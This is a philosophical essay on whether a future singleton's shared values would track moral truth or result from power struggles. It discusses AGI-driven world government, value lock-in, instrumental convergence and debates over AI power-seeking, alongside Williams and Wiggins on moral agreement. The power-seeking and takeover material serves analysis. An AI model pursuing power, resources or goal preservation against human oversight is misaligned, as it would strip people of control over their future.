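# Would a Singleton's Shared Values Reflect Moral Truth or the Outcome of Power Struggles?

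## What a singleton is and what agreement in values means

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The word comes from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its political sense in the late 1990s. The standard account is his short note *What is a Singleton?* (2005), published in a philosophy journal in 2006.

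The term is used in work on the long-term future of humanity, including work that discusses whether a singleton would be good. That depends heavily on what it would value. Suppose one formed and, after some centuries, everybody in it cared about the same things. They might have reasoned their way to what is really good, or they might have inherited their values from whoever won the last war or from a bargain that nobody much liked at the time. They would probably feel equally sure of their values in each case.

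According to Bostrom, the top agency could prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and could exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The United Nations falls far short of being a singleton, since it levies no taxes and its strongest members can defy it. Even a true world government would not qualify if independent space colonies or an alien civilisation lay within reach. Many singletons could exist in one universe, provided they were too far apart to affect one another.

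A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could meet this definition. So could a superintelligent machine (one far cleverer than any human) if nobody else could threaten it or thwart its plans. Such a machine might only guarantee security in the background, and the people living under it might hardly notice it.

One of Bostrom's examples of a singleton has no ruler. In it, a moral code tells its followers to favor one another. Once enough people follow the code and can check on one another well enough, outsiders do better by joining, so the code may spread until everyone follows it. If it is also prescriptive enough to coordinate what the whole world does, Bostrom counts the result as a singleton.

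All these cases share the ability to solve global coordination problems, in which parties acting separately bring about a result that all of them would have wished to avoid. Arms races are a familiar example. An earlier paper, *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), describes a less familiar one, in a future population of minds that can copy themselves almost instantly. Some of these minds spend part of their resources on what Bostrom calls hobbies, activities that they value but that earn nothing. They fall behind the minds that spend everything on growth, and unless property rights are nearly perfect, they eventually die out. A society could protect its hobbyists by taxing everyone else, but a neighbouring society that did not would then outgrow it, so the protection may last only if there is a single independent agent at the top.

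### The singleton hypothesis

Bostrom also put forward a prediction, which he calls the singleton hypothesis: sooner or later, the intelligent life that began on Earth will come together in a singleton. He treats this as an open question but thinks the hypothesis is more likely true than not. He does not derive this opinion from a model, and some of his reasons are much stronger than others.

One reason to expect a singleton is the historical trend towards larger political units. Hunter-gatherer bands gave way to chiefdoms, then to city-states and nation states, and more recently to multinational organisations and regional alliances. If the trend continues, it ends in a single unit. But it has not been steady, since the break-up of the European empires and of the Soviet Union created new sovereign states. A catastrophe might also push the world towards unity, as the two world wars led to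 the League of Nations and the United Nations. However, both bodies left their members sovereign, so they are precedents for limited cooperation after a disaster rather than for a single authority.

According to Bostrom, better surveillance, reliable lie detection and mind control would help a singleton form, while the spread of cryptography would hinder any version that relied on strong central control. Surveillance and mind control might also make a singleton permanently stable once it existed. The hypothesis that a singleton will eventually form is more plausible if singletons seldom or never dissolve, because one then needs to form only once.

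Bostrom also expects support for a singleton to grow if people come to see that nothing else will solve their coordination problems. But in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi names three conditions that could each in principle stop the same competitive pressures: world government, strong coordination among many separate states, and a strong advantage for defenders over attackers. A world that feared competition would therefore have alternatives to a singleton. Bostrom also allows that "enlightened resistance" might make a singleton less likely if its costs looked too high.

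His remaining reason is that one agency might gain a decisive technological lead and use it to stop the others from catching up. Recent versions of this argument concern artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, though METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that definitions vary. These versions also rely on the idea of an intelligence explosion, which goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) reasoned that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that far surpassed every human at such work could design better machines, and those could design better ones still.

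Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note from an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how a single AGI project could become a world government. Whoever builds the first AGI has to decide what rules it will follow, and the obvious choice is to give the project's governing board the final say. If an intelligence explosion then carries the project far beyond its rivals, the board may be able to disarm other powers, or to manoeuvre them into compliance without force. It would then be a de facto world government. The argument assumes that the explosion is fast, sustained and concentrated in one project, and Forethought claims only that nobody can yet rule this out. It also assumes that other actors fail to intervene in time, though a government could seize control of a private company, and rival countries could threaten war or withhold the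 parts needed to make computer chips.

### One ruler, many values

The definition of a singleton doesn't require its inhabitants to agree with one another. In a mailing-list post written while he was still looking for a good definition, Bostrom (1998) said that the concept did not imply "a unity of mind" and that a singleton could contain many independent minds. His later note compares a singleton to a liberal democratic state, whose citizens pursue quite disparate goals. A devout Catholic and a militant atheist can pay the same taxes, obey the same courts and vote in the same elections while each hopes the other's outlook will die out. If their government expanded to cover the whole planet, they would be part of a singleton without having changed their views.

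The goals of the top agency are distinct from the values of the people under it. According to the entry Pablo created for the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, humanity would have to behave roughly like a coherent agent to constitute a singleton. This doesn't require people to agree, since either a respected constitution or a secret police can produce coherent behaviour.

The hypothesis does not specify what the agency aims at. One possibility in the 1998 post is a singleton that aims to let humans and their successors pursue their own goals free of coercion. Most people might be able to live under that rule even if it were nobody's deepest value. *Existential Risks* describes a much worse case, in which a small group controls the first superintelligence and selects its goals, so that the resulting world reflects only the group's idiosyncratic values. The group's subjects might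 still privately loathe what their rulers were doing.

Having one ruler also doesn't make values permanent. *What is lock in* includes the physicist Jess Riedel's definition of lock-in (roughly, the loss of most of the futures that had been likely), which is given in terms of an AGI singleton *with stable values*. That qualifier would be unnecessary if every singleton had stable values. A singleton might even deliberately maintain a variety of societies to guard against its own mistakes.

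### Which came first

Where the members of a singleton do agree, their agreement may be older than the singleton or may be its product.

Bostrom calls the first possibility "convergent evolution", in which all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures come to accept fundamentally the same values. Those values, together with everyone who held them, would then count as an agency in his broad sense, and the world would have become a singleton without anyone having conquered it. This seems a little quick, because shared values make coordination easier but people still need some means of coordinating. Everyone in a burning theatre may want everyone to get out alive and still jam the doors. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, argues more generally that a society could fail to bring about what a single moral view recommends even if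 that view motivated nearly everyone in it.

The other possibility is that power comes first and agreement follows. No singleton has yet existed, so the examples come from lesser powers. Forethought cites the Mormon Church, which endorsed polygamy in the nineteenth century and came under intense pressure from the US federal government to give it up. In 1890 the Church's president, Wilford Woodruff, announced a revelation against plural marriage. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, and there is no reason to think they are pretending. Forethought also cites Germany and Japan after the Second World War, where people at first conformed outwardly to democratic values and in time came to believe in them.

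Some cases mix the two. The self-enforcing moral code starts with a group of believers, but its later recruits join because joining benefits them. A coalition of countries that already agree on many things might also found a singleton and then spread their outlook to everyone else. Forethought, for instance, suggests that if the first AGI project might become a world government, there is more reason to want a coalition of democracies to run it.

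Knowing whether the singleton or the agreement in values came first narrows the possible explanations of the agreement, but doesn't settle which is right. If the agreement came first, the singleton cannot have imposed it, though earlier conquerors may have. If the singleton came first, it may have indoctrinated its people, or it may have given them the peace and schooling to think clearly for the first time.

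### Agreement about what

People can agree on many things without sharing values in the sense that matters here. Someone who saves for a holiday values the money as a means and the holiday, or the pleasure of it, for its own sake. Philosophers call the first kind of value instrumental and the second final.

Forethought points out that much of today's moral agreement concerns goods such as health, wealth and autonomy, which are useful for almost any purpose. For example, hedonists think pleasure makes a life go well, while supporters of a rival theory think getting what one wants does. Neither group values physical health for its own sake, but both see it as useful, so today they can support the same hospitals. With enough technology, they would disagree about what to aim for. The hedonist's ideal might turn out to be an undifferentiated state of bliss in which a person had hardly any preferences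 left to satisfy, and on the other theory that could be a poor life.

Disagreement can mislead in the same way. Two people with exactly the same values may disagree over whether to legalise euthanasia only because they expect different consequences from it.

Two people can also describe their values in the same words and still be in conflict. If two brothers each want the family farm for himself, their desires are similar, but they can't both get what they want. Most people care more about whether they themselves starve than about whether people in general do, and a world in which everyone was equally selfish would be full of conflict. For values to unite a singleton as Bostrom's convergent route requires, its members must want the same states of the world to come about, regardless of who benefits.

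### Truth and motivation

Shared values can reflect moral truth only if there is moral truth to reflect. Moral realists think some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks or wants. A realist will typically say that beating a dog for fun is wrong, and would still be wrong if everyone enjoyed watching it. Anti-realists deny that any moral claims are true in this way. Some, following the philosopher J. L. Mackie, think moral claims purport to describe something that doesn't exist, much as claims about unicorns do. Others think moral judgements express attitudes, much as booing does, and describe nothing.

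Subjectivism is the variety that matters most for arguments about the future. It holds that what is good depends on someone's preferences, somewhat as coffee is good for someone who likes it. The simplest version uses the person's current preferences, while more sophisticated versions use the preferences the person would have after reflection. For example, a diner who has ordered oysters wants them now, but would not want them after learning that they were spoiled.

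The labels are not entirely settled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) roughly defines realism as the view that moral judgements can be true or false and that some are literally true, which a subjectivist can accept. Hassan's *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* defines it as the view that there are *objective* moral facts. This stricter definition is more helpful here, because asking whether a singleton's values reflect truth or power means something different if subjectivism is right. For the simplest kind of subjectivist, a singleton's values are "accurate" when they match that subjectivist's own present preferences. Since people's preferences differ, no singleton's values could be accurate by everyone's standard.

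Hassan reports that many philosophers have also argued that moral realism is false if some moral disagreements would survive among rational, open-minded people who knew all the relevant non-moral facts. But the absence of disagreement doesn't show that the shared values are true. The argument concerns people who are reasoning well, and a population that agrees because its grandparents lost a war may never have reasoned about its values.

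Externalists believe that someone can know what is good without caring about it. Internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges it right to keep an awkward promise must be moved, at least a little, to keep it. Externalists think the judgement moves a person only in combination with some desire, such as a desire to be a decent person, which most people have and a few may lack.

The philosopher Michael Smith defends internalism by pointing out that people's motives reliably change when their moral judgements do. A woman who protests outside an abortion clinic will normally stop if a friend persuades her that abortion is permissible. Externalists reply that a standing desire to do what is right explains the change just as well. They add that some people appear to make moral judgements and remain entirely indifferent to them. Internalists answer that such people are insincere or have not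 grasped what moral words mean.

If externalism is true, everyone in a singleton could know what was right and do nothing about it. Internalism makes that harder, but the motive it guarantees can be very weak. Mackie reads Plato as holding the much stronger view that anyone who truly saw the Good would pursue it against every contrary inclination. On this view, philosopher-kings could have unchecked power because their education had shown them the Good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contemporary philosophers appear to unanimously reject the idea that moral motivation ordinarily overrides all other motives.

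## Four accounts of where future values come from

A singleton's people could act on moral truth only if their values had first come to match it. *Should we expect moral convergence?*, an unsigned and undated working draft, distinguishes several possible origins for those values. The draft describes its ideas as very early and speculative, and it deliberately leaves some terms vague. Its distinctions are still useful because they don't depend on its tentative arguments about which account is right.

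Moral convergence means that many different civilisations, given time, arrive at roughly the correct values. The draft uses "correct" in a sense meant to fit every view of morality except nihilism, the view that nothing is good or bad. A subjectivist can read "correct values" as "the values I would want future people to have, after ideal reflection".

Power convergence means that many different civilisations eventually arrive at similar values because those values help their holders gain or keep power. The draft adds that these values would have almost nothing to do with the correct ones, and would instead serve something like economic power, technological power or population size. The definition is better without that addition, because it shouldn't settle whether competition favours good values. Honesty, for example, might be good and also help a society grow rich.

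If path dependence is true, civilisations end up with different values, and those values depend on early events, such as who won a particular war. The draft counts values as depending on early events only if someone who knew about those events could predict the values, at least to some extent. Next spring's weather doesn't depend on today's weather in this sense. Today's weather may well determine next spring's, but the system is too chaotic for any forecaster to predict one from the other.

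If a civilisation's values change in that chaotic way, the draft calls the result a random walk, or random drift. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* suggests that even moral reflection may be partly a random walk. Two people who start at the same spot and each walk ten metres will still be close together, but that is no reason to expect them to be close after a hundred miles. People today have done very little moral reflection, and that may be the only reason they agree on some things.

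### A thousand reruns

Suppose history ran a thousand times. Every run starts ten thousand years ago with the same people in the same places, but small accidents differ, such as which fleet a storm sinks or which child survives a fever. Every run eventually produces a singleton, and the people in each singleton come to share the same final values with one another. An observer records each singleton's values at the same date in the very distant future.

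Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, uses a similar observer to explain what it means for an institution to be likely to last. That probability is roughly the one an extremely well-informed observer would give after watching the histories of millions of civilisations like ours.

The four accounts predict different results:

| Account | Final values across the thousand runs | Do early events in a run help to predict its values? |
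|---|---|---|
| Moral convergence | Nearly the same in every run, and roughly correct | No, since nearly every run ends the same way |
| Power convergence | Nearly the same in every run, because they help their holders gain or keep power | No, since nearly every run ends the same way |
| Path dependence | Very different from run to run | Yes |
| Random drift | Very different from run to run | No |

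Moral convergence and power convergence both predict a tight cluster of values, so an observer who looked only at the spread of values couldn't tell them apart. To do that, the observer would need to know which values are correct, or at least why the runs converged.

It would be easier to separate path dependence from random drift. It would be path dependence if runs in which one particular religion dominated the early empires usually ended with values resembling that religion's, and other runs usually didn't. It would be drift if records of the early empires didn't help predict the final values.

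Whether the observer sees drift or path dependence can depend on which events count as early. Suppose values change unpredictably for thousands of years and then a world government fixes them permanently. The observer could not predict the final values at all from records of the first cities, but might predict nearly all of them from records of the year before the government acted. The observer would therefore classify the same thousand runs as drift using the earlier records and as path dependence using the later ones.

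The results could also be mixed. Suppose that 400 of the runs fall early on under AI dictatorships, each of which permanently imposes different values. The people in the other 600 argue freely for centuries and all arrive at the same, correct values. Moral convergence would still be true as defined in *Should we expect moral convergence?*, because the definition covers only "sufficiently good" civilisations. These are civilisations that avoid extinction, permanent collapse, AI dictatorship and other clear cases of lock-in for the next thousand years.

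The draft also has a weak and a strong version of path dependence. The weak version concerns civilisations in general, and the strong version concerns sufficiently good ones. In this example weak path dependence would be true, because of the 400 dictatorships, and strong path dependence would be false. (The draft divides random drift in the same way.)

The restriction to sufficiently good civilisations leaves out too much for a question about singletons, because some singletons might begin with the kind of takeover that the draft excludes. Anyone who doesn't know how a singleton will form has to count all thousand runs to work out what it would value.

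### Two meanings of "the outcome of power struggles"

People who suspect that a singleton's values would be the outcome of power struggles might have power convergence in mind. On this account, it matters little who wins any particular war, because competition favours the same values in nearly every run of history. A victor who held other values would lose either those values or its position.

They might instead mean that whoever won imposed its own values, whatever those were. This is a form of path dependence. Every run has a power struggle and a winner, but the winners' values differ from run to run and may have had nothing to do with why they won.

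The Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire shows how hard it can be to tell which of these happened. Mexico became overwhelmingly Catholic after the conquest. Perhaps Catholicism helped the Spaniards win by making them more united or more determined. Or perhaps it just happened to be the religion of invaders who had steel, horses, smallpox and alliances with the Aztecs' enemies. If so, Muslim invaders with the same advantages might have made Mexico Muslim.

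If power convergence is true, there is little point in helping the side with better values win, because competition will eventually undo the result. But if the winner's values persist, helping the right side could be one of the most important things anyone ever does. A singleton could then have excellent values because decent people happened to win a power struggle, rather than because power favours decency.

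The two can also be combined. In every run, competition might eliminate any moral code that forbids self-defence, while all other values depend on who happens to win. The observer would then find a thousand singletons that all approved of self-defence and agreed on little else. All their values would be outcomes of power struggles, but in two senses, since they would approve of self-defence because competition had eliminated the alternative and hold their other values because of who happened to win.

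Random drift could produce values that owe little to truth or to power. A conqueror might impose its values on the whole world, but over the next hundred thousand years those values might change so much at random that nobody could guess from them who the conqueror was.

*Should we expect moral convergence?* argues that the best way to improve the future depends on how likely moral convergence is. If it is about 50 per cent likely, the best plan is to help civilisation survive in reasonable shape and leave the rest to future people. But if its probability, given survival, is one in a billion, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point raises the chance of the best outcome by only one in a hundred billion, and promoting particular values may well achieve more.

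The calculation counts only the best outcome. Many futures that fall short of it might still be well worth having, so survival could matter a great deal even if moral convergence were very unlikely. Still, the example shows that the choice between protecting the future and steering it can depend heavily on which account is right.

### Why agreement inside one world proves little

The thought experiment stipulates that everyone within a given singleton shares the same values, so people in any of the thousand singletons would find that everyone agreed with them, whichever of the four accounts was true.

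Having billions of them wouldn't help. Nearly every country uses a seven-day week, but the practice spread from one society to another, so its popularity doesn't show that a rerun of history would produce a week of the same length. By contrast, as Forethought notes, flight evolved in animals more than once. Insects, birds and bats evolved it independently, which is good evidence that natural selection tends to produce wings.

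A reader comments at the top of *Should we expect moral convergence?* that past moral convergence is evidence of future convergence only to the extent that it came from factors that many societies shared but that acted on each independently, rather than from one society's influence on another. A singleton that had taught everyone the same morality would be an extreme case of such influence.

Real evidence about whether values converge across worlds would have to come from something more like a second, independent history. The draft mentions two candidates, though for another reason. If humanity died out but other vertebrates survived, intelligent life might evolve again on Earth within the next billion years. There might also be civilisations elsewhere in the universe. Neither is available for comparison at present. A singleton would also have absorbed or outlasted every independent society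 within its reach, so its people would have fewer existing societies to compare with their own than people have today.

### What could last and what would happen

*AGI and Lock-in* begins with five claims about the long-run future. Claim A is that humanity will almost certainly go extinct within a million years. Claim B is that Darwinian pressures will spread intelligent life through the stars and quickly turn it into whatever reproduces best. Claim C is that moral reflection will reliably lead intelligent life to some specific "higher" goal, such as making all creatures as happy as possible. Claim D is that nobody will ever be able to predict what intelligent beings will choose over the following thousand years. Claim E is that people could make many features of society last for millions or trillions of years, but those features could take many different forms, so the long-run future depends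 on what happens early on.

Claims A to D overlap with the four accounts but don't match them exactly. Claim B is an extreme form of power convergence in which only reproduction counts as success. In other forms, a small, childless elite might do very well. Claim C resembles moral convergence but doesn't require the goal to be correct. If honest reflection led the people in every run to the same mistake, C would be true and moral convergence would be false. Claim D is close to random drift but stronger, because under random drift values might eventually stop changing. Claim A has no counterpart among the four accounts, which all concern civilisations that survive.

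Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's argument for claim E, which sounds a lot like path dependence, is mostly about what would be feasible. They argue that AGI would make it possible to preserve detailed values without losing any information, and to build institutions that competently pursue those values for as long as nobody stops them. If most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could last for at least millions of years. They say much less about whether anyone would want to do this.

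They also deny that the future must be very contingent, since most people might reach fairly similar ideas of what is good after thinking for long enough. They consider D unlikely but accept that someone could reasonably argue that the world will probably end up as A, B or C describes.

So even if almost any values could be preserved, as claim E requires, all thousand runs might still end with the same ones. Path dependence is the further claim that the runs would end with different values. The feasibility of lasting institutions doesn't establish that claim, but it removes one reason to doubt it, namely that no early winner's values could survive long enough to matter.

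Forethought also recognises a possible exception to claim E. If some form of moral realism is true, institutions that take philosophy seriously might all end up behaving very similarly, wherever they started. Only institutions that refused to pursue certain philosophical questions could then hold on to whatever values they liked. The observer would find very similar outcomes among the runs that allowed free inquiry and widely varying outcomes among those that banned it.

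### Agreement on means

The observer has to record what each singleton values for its own sake, which is easy to confuse with the policies it supports. For example, hedonists support the same hospitals as people who believe in getting what one wants. If each group listed improvements in order of priority, as Forethought suggests, the early items would be much the same, such as curing the diseases that are easiest to cure and ending extreme poverty.

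As people gain power, they get further down the two lists, and eventually the lists have nothing left in common. At that point, a course of action that leads to a nearly ideal future by one standard may rule out a nearly ideal future by the other. An observer who visited the thousand runs while they were all still building hospitals might report overwhelming convergence, but on returning a million years later might find that the runs had almost nothing in common.

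Agreement on means can also come from rivalry. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defends the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things, such as survival, because these would help them achieve almost any final goal in a wide range of situations. An agent that survives, for instance, can keep working towards its goal. He is mainly concerned with artificial minds but applies the idea to people as well.

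Bostrom pairs the instrumental convergence thesis with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. A brilliant planner could in principle want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Together the two theses describe minds that want different things and still behave alike in many ways.

One of Bostrom's convergent goals, protecting one's final goals from change, helps to preserve differences in final values. An agent that wants something in the distant future is more likely to get it if it keeps wanting it. A ruler devoted to God and a ruler devoted to paperclips would therefore both care how their successors were educated, and their successors would go on disagreeing. Bostrom allows for exceptions, such as an agent that changes its own goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain.

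Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes the thesis more precise. He considers a rational agent whose final goals are drawn at random, with no outcome favoured over any other. A goal counts as convergent, roughly, if such an agent would be more likely than not to pursue it. Tarsney defines power in several ways and shows that it is convergent under each definition, though to varying degrees.

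But he also proves that neither power nor any other convergent goal can rank all the options an agent might face. For instance, whether a navy or an army gives a king more power may depend on whether he wants islands or his neighbour's farmland, so nobody can predict which he will build without knowing what he wants.

This problem shrinks as an agent gets closer to absolute power. An option that would let an agent bring about any outcome would serve it at least as well as any other, whatever it wanted. Tarsney therefore concludes that instrumental convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. Anyone close to founding a singleton has such a chance. The observer should therefore expect the leading contenders in many runs to behave alike, for example by hoarding resources and spying on their rivals, but this similarity would be poor evidence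 that they wanted power for the same purpose.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that Bostrom's thesis conflates the claim that certain things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals with the claim that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because agents usually have more than one goal. Thorstad says, for example, that he could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare.

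The amount of power sought also matters. Most people want some money and influence, but hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity, and most would find the prospect unappealing. Thorstad criticises the argument that advanced AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. He concludes that the leading defences of instrumental convergence don't establish such a strong claim.

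The distinction between what would be useful and what agents would do seems right, but it is less reassuring about singletons than about agents in general, because a singleton needs only one founder. If one ruler in a thousand wants to control the world and the rest find the idea distasteful, the eventual winner is still quite likely to be that ruler, unless the others unite to stop them.

Thorstad also criticises arguments based on counting possible values, and his criticism applies to the reruns. He values helping an old lady across the street and strongly disvalues robbing her. One could imagine those two attitudes swapped, or imagine him valuing one of many other crimes instead. The number of such possibilities doesn't make it likely that he would have become a criminal, because his values came from an upbringing and some capacity to learn, not from a random draw. Similarly, the vast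 number of possible final values doesn't imply that a thousand runs would scatter widely among them. How widely they scatter depends on the processes that give civilisations their values.

A strong form of instrumental convergence counts against power convergence, even though both concern things that are useful for gaining power. If every contender pursued power equally well whatever its final values, competition would not favour one set of final values over another. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman similarly argue that if AI systems were equally good at pursuing instrumental goals whatever their final goals, some values would mostly lose their tendency to outcompete others. The winner would then be whoever had the best starting position or the best luck, and each run of the contest would end with a different winner's values.

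Thorstad's bank robbery example suggests the opposite. If agents have scruples they won't give up for power, their final values affect how well they compete. The contenders with the fewest scruples might win in run after run, which would be power convergence, although scruples can also make it easier to find allies.

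## How to tell whether agreement comes from truth or from power

To tell whether agreement on values comes from moral truth or from power, we have to know why people agree. Thirty children may all write that the Battle of Hastings took place in 1066 because each learned the date, or because twenty-nine copied from the thirtieth. Their answers are the same in both cases, and copying doesn't make the date wrong.

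### Williams's contrast between science and ethics

The philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), compared science with ethics by asking what would best explain agreement in each. In science, investigators should ideally come to agree on an answer because it reflects how things are. For example, the best explanation of why chemists in Paris and Tokyo agree that water contains hydrogen is partly that it does. Williams thought we cannot coherently hope for this kind of agreement in ethics, at least on very general questions.

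He thought human beings might well come to share an ethical outlook. But he argued that even if they did, it would be a mistake to suppose that the way things are had led them to it.

Critics such as Richard Rorty object that "the way things are" can't explain anyone's beliefs. If people describe the world using their current beliefs, they only repeat those beliefs, and if they don't describe it at all, they have nothing to explain the beliefs with. Williams replies that some beliefs depend much less than others on the peculiarities of the believer. People know that grass is green. A creature with different eyes might have no idea of green but could still measure the light that grass reflects. Williams's "absolute conception" is a description of the world that any competent investigators could reach, however different they were from humans. It should also help explain how humans reached it,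 and biology and neuroscience already explain part of this.

Williams accepts that there is ethical knowledge. Concepts such as cruelty and cowardice, which he calls "thick", describe and evaluate at once. Whether a soldier was a coward depends on what he did under fire, and people who use the word can agree about new cases and correct their mistakes. A society that had never questioned its own concepts could know a good deal about who was a coward. But to judge whether theirs is a good way of living compared with others, its members need very general words such as "right", and Williams thinks the facts don't guide the use of those words in the same way.

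He illustrates the problem with colour vision. A scientific explanation of how people see colours also supports their trust in their eyes, because it shows how colour vision helps them find their way around the physical world. An explanation of a society's values would show how those values help people find their way around that society. But almost any values, including those of a slave-owning aristocracy, do this for the people who grew up with them. A singleton's anthropologists might therefore establish that its values worked smoothly without getting any closer to knowing whether they were right.

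Anyone who thinks one moral outlook is true also has to explain why so many people missed it. Optics can explain why a straight stick looks bent in water, but Williams thinks ethical theories have no comparable explanation of moral error. *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (Williams, 2005) makes this objection to liberals who regard liberalism as the moral truth. It argues that they cannot adequately explain why this truth first became evident in Europe, from the late seventeenth century onwards, or what had hidden it from everyone else.

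Williams thinks one kind of ethical objectivity makes sense, in which research into human needs and motives might show that a particular way of life suits people best. He doubts that research will show this, because human nature probably leaves many options open and the various kinds of human excellence aren't all compatible. If people did converge on such a life, their agreement would support this kind of objectivity only if nobody had forced it on them.

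Suppose, he says, that Martians threaten to destroy the planet unless human beings agree on a certain form of ethical life. People might do so within a couple of generations, and their agreement would show that they wanted to survive. To maintain it, the Martians would have to keep people frightened, destroy their capacity to reflect or give them a powerful myth. If people still lived contentedly without any of these, the Martians would have given humanity a satisfactory way of life, though perhaps only one of several. The evidence for this would be people's ability to live that way stably while reflecting on it, not the original threat.

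This example shows that what sustains an agreement now can differ from how it began. The same could be true of a singleton, so knowing whether it began with a conquest or a treaty wouldn't be enough to tell whether it now passes Williams's test.

### Wiggins and vindicatory explanations

Some philosophers allow that truth could help explain moral agreement. In *Prawda i prawdziwość sądów moralnych*, a Polish translation of an essay on truth and moral judgement, David Wiggins (1990) lists five features that any true statement must have. One is that, in favourable conditions, people who consider the statement will tend to agree on it, and the best explanation of their agreement will require it to be true. He adds that unanimity alone doesn't count. In a choir, each new singer may take up a note only because the others are singing it, so the sound grows louder without anyone gaining a better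 reason to sing that note.

Wiggins's model for the right kind of agreement is arithmetic. Practically everyone believes that 7 + 5 = 12 because any other answer would lead to a contradiction, so a person who works it out properly has nothing else to think. Anyone who gives this explanation must also accept that 7 + 5 = 12. Wiggins elsewhere calls such explanations "vindicatory", because they support the belief they explain. They don't require numbers to act on anyone's brain, so a moral realist who wants a similar explanation of moral agreement needn't suppose that wrongness does either.

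Wiggins tests the idea against a challenge from Gilbert Harman's *The Nature of Morality* (1977). A physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber concludes that a proton has passed through it, and the best explanation of the trail includes a proton. Someone who sees hooligans pour petrol over a cat and set it alight concludes that they are doing wrong. According to Harman, we can explain the witness's reaction by what the hooligans did and how the witness was brought up, without assuming that the act really was wrong.

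But Wiggins points out that the appeal to upbringing leaves open why parents taught their children to abhor such acts. They may have had no particular reason, or they may have done it because the acts are callous and needlessly cruel, in which case the cruelty is part of the explanation. Cruelty is a thick concept, however, and Williams already grants that people can know whether something is cruel. The harder cases for Wiggins are judgements about what someone must do.

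In a 1991 paper, Wiggins offered slavery as a moral counterpart to the sum. He argued that once people have properly considered what slavery is, there is nothing else to think but that it is unjust and insupportable. In his view, someone who still disagrees after going through all the considerations has abandoned the point of view that people can share. He did not mean that everyone in history had been in a position to see this.

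Williams replied that there may be nothing else *for us* to think, given the moral vocabulary we happen to use. Boys who torment a cat, for instance, may think only that it's fun. This example is not very convincing, since the boys could find it fun and also know that it is cruel, much as a planter could know that slavery was profitable without having settled whether it was just.

Williams has a better objection in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*. Every consistent piece of mathematics belongs to mathematics, even if mathematicians ignore it as trivial, but consistent bodies of ethical thought can conflict with one another. A code that demands revenge for an insult and one that demands forgiveness may each be consistent, so looking for contradictions will not eliminate either.

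Wiggins sees much the same problem with Kant's test, which asks whether a person could will that everybody act on the same principle. He finds no guarantee that only one principle would pass the test in any given situation. If several pass, culture may best explain why one society settled on one of them, and a historian who gives that explanation can still reject the principle.

*Truth, Marks of Truth, and Conditionals* (2022) also casts doubt on Wiggins's general claim that convergence is a mark of truth. Wiggins allows that some questions may be unanswerable because nobody will ever be well placed to investigate them. So a lack of agreement is only weak evidence that there is nothing to agree about.

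Wiggins has at least shown what a realist living in a singleton should look for. If everyone opposed torture, the realist would need to show that they did so because of considerations that leave a careful person no other conclusion, and that this explains their agreement better than what they were taught at school. Their agreement would not be enough, even if the realist could also establish that torture is wrong.

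### When power produces the agreement

The school syllabus is a problem above all when those who control it also want people to accept their rule. Williams's *In the Beginning Was the Deed* offers one response, the critical theory principle, named after a tradition of social criticism that looks for hidden effects of power on belief. Under this principle, people's acceptance of a justification for coercive power doesn't count if that same power produced their acceptance. If a king's schools teach that God chose him to rule, and people believe it because he controls the schools, he can't cite their belief to support his right to rule.

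Williams starts from the axiom that might does not imply right. A state claims that its subjects would be wrong to resist it, which a robber need not do, so the state owes them a justification. But coercion can train people to accept almost anything, and their acceptance would then show only that the coercion had worked.

He considers the principle sound but admits it is hard to say what counts as "produced by" coercive power. Governments make children go to school, where they learn that the earth goes round the sun. It would be odd to call that belief worthless because of the coercion, but less odd to say the same of a belief in the government's virtues learned in a civics lesson.

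In *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop*, Newey describes how Williams tries to tell whether agreement comes from power by asking whether the ruled would still accept their rulers' legitimacy if they were not subject to force. Williams had asked a related question in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), namely whether people would give up a belief if they properly understood how they had come to hold it. The two questions can have different answers, since a man who no longer fears the police may still hold a belief he first formed out of fear, but might give it up if he read their files.

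The Mormon Church's renunciation of polygamy is a good test case because the pressure on the Church is well documented. Congress banned bigamy in the territories in 1862. In 1882 it took away polygamists' right to vote and made it easier to imprison them, and more than a thousand men went to prison. In 1887 it dissolved the Church as a corporation and authorised the seizure of most of its property. The Supreme Court upheld the seizure in May 1890, and Wilford Woodruff issued his declaration against plural marriage that September. He later told Church members that God had shown him what would happen if the practice continued, including the loss of their temples and the imprisonment of their leaders. Even by Woodruff's account, which treats the change as a revelation, federal pressure was part of the reason for it.

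Someone might now argue that the federal government was right to use such force because Mormons have come to agree with it about polygamy. The critical theory principle would rule out this argument if the force produced the agreement. The force clearly made the Church comply in 1890, but it did less to change beliefs, since some leaders secretly kept authorising plural marriages for years and the Church had to issue a second declaration in 1904.

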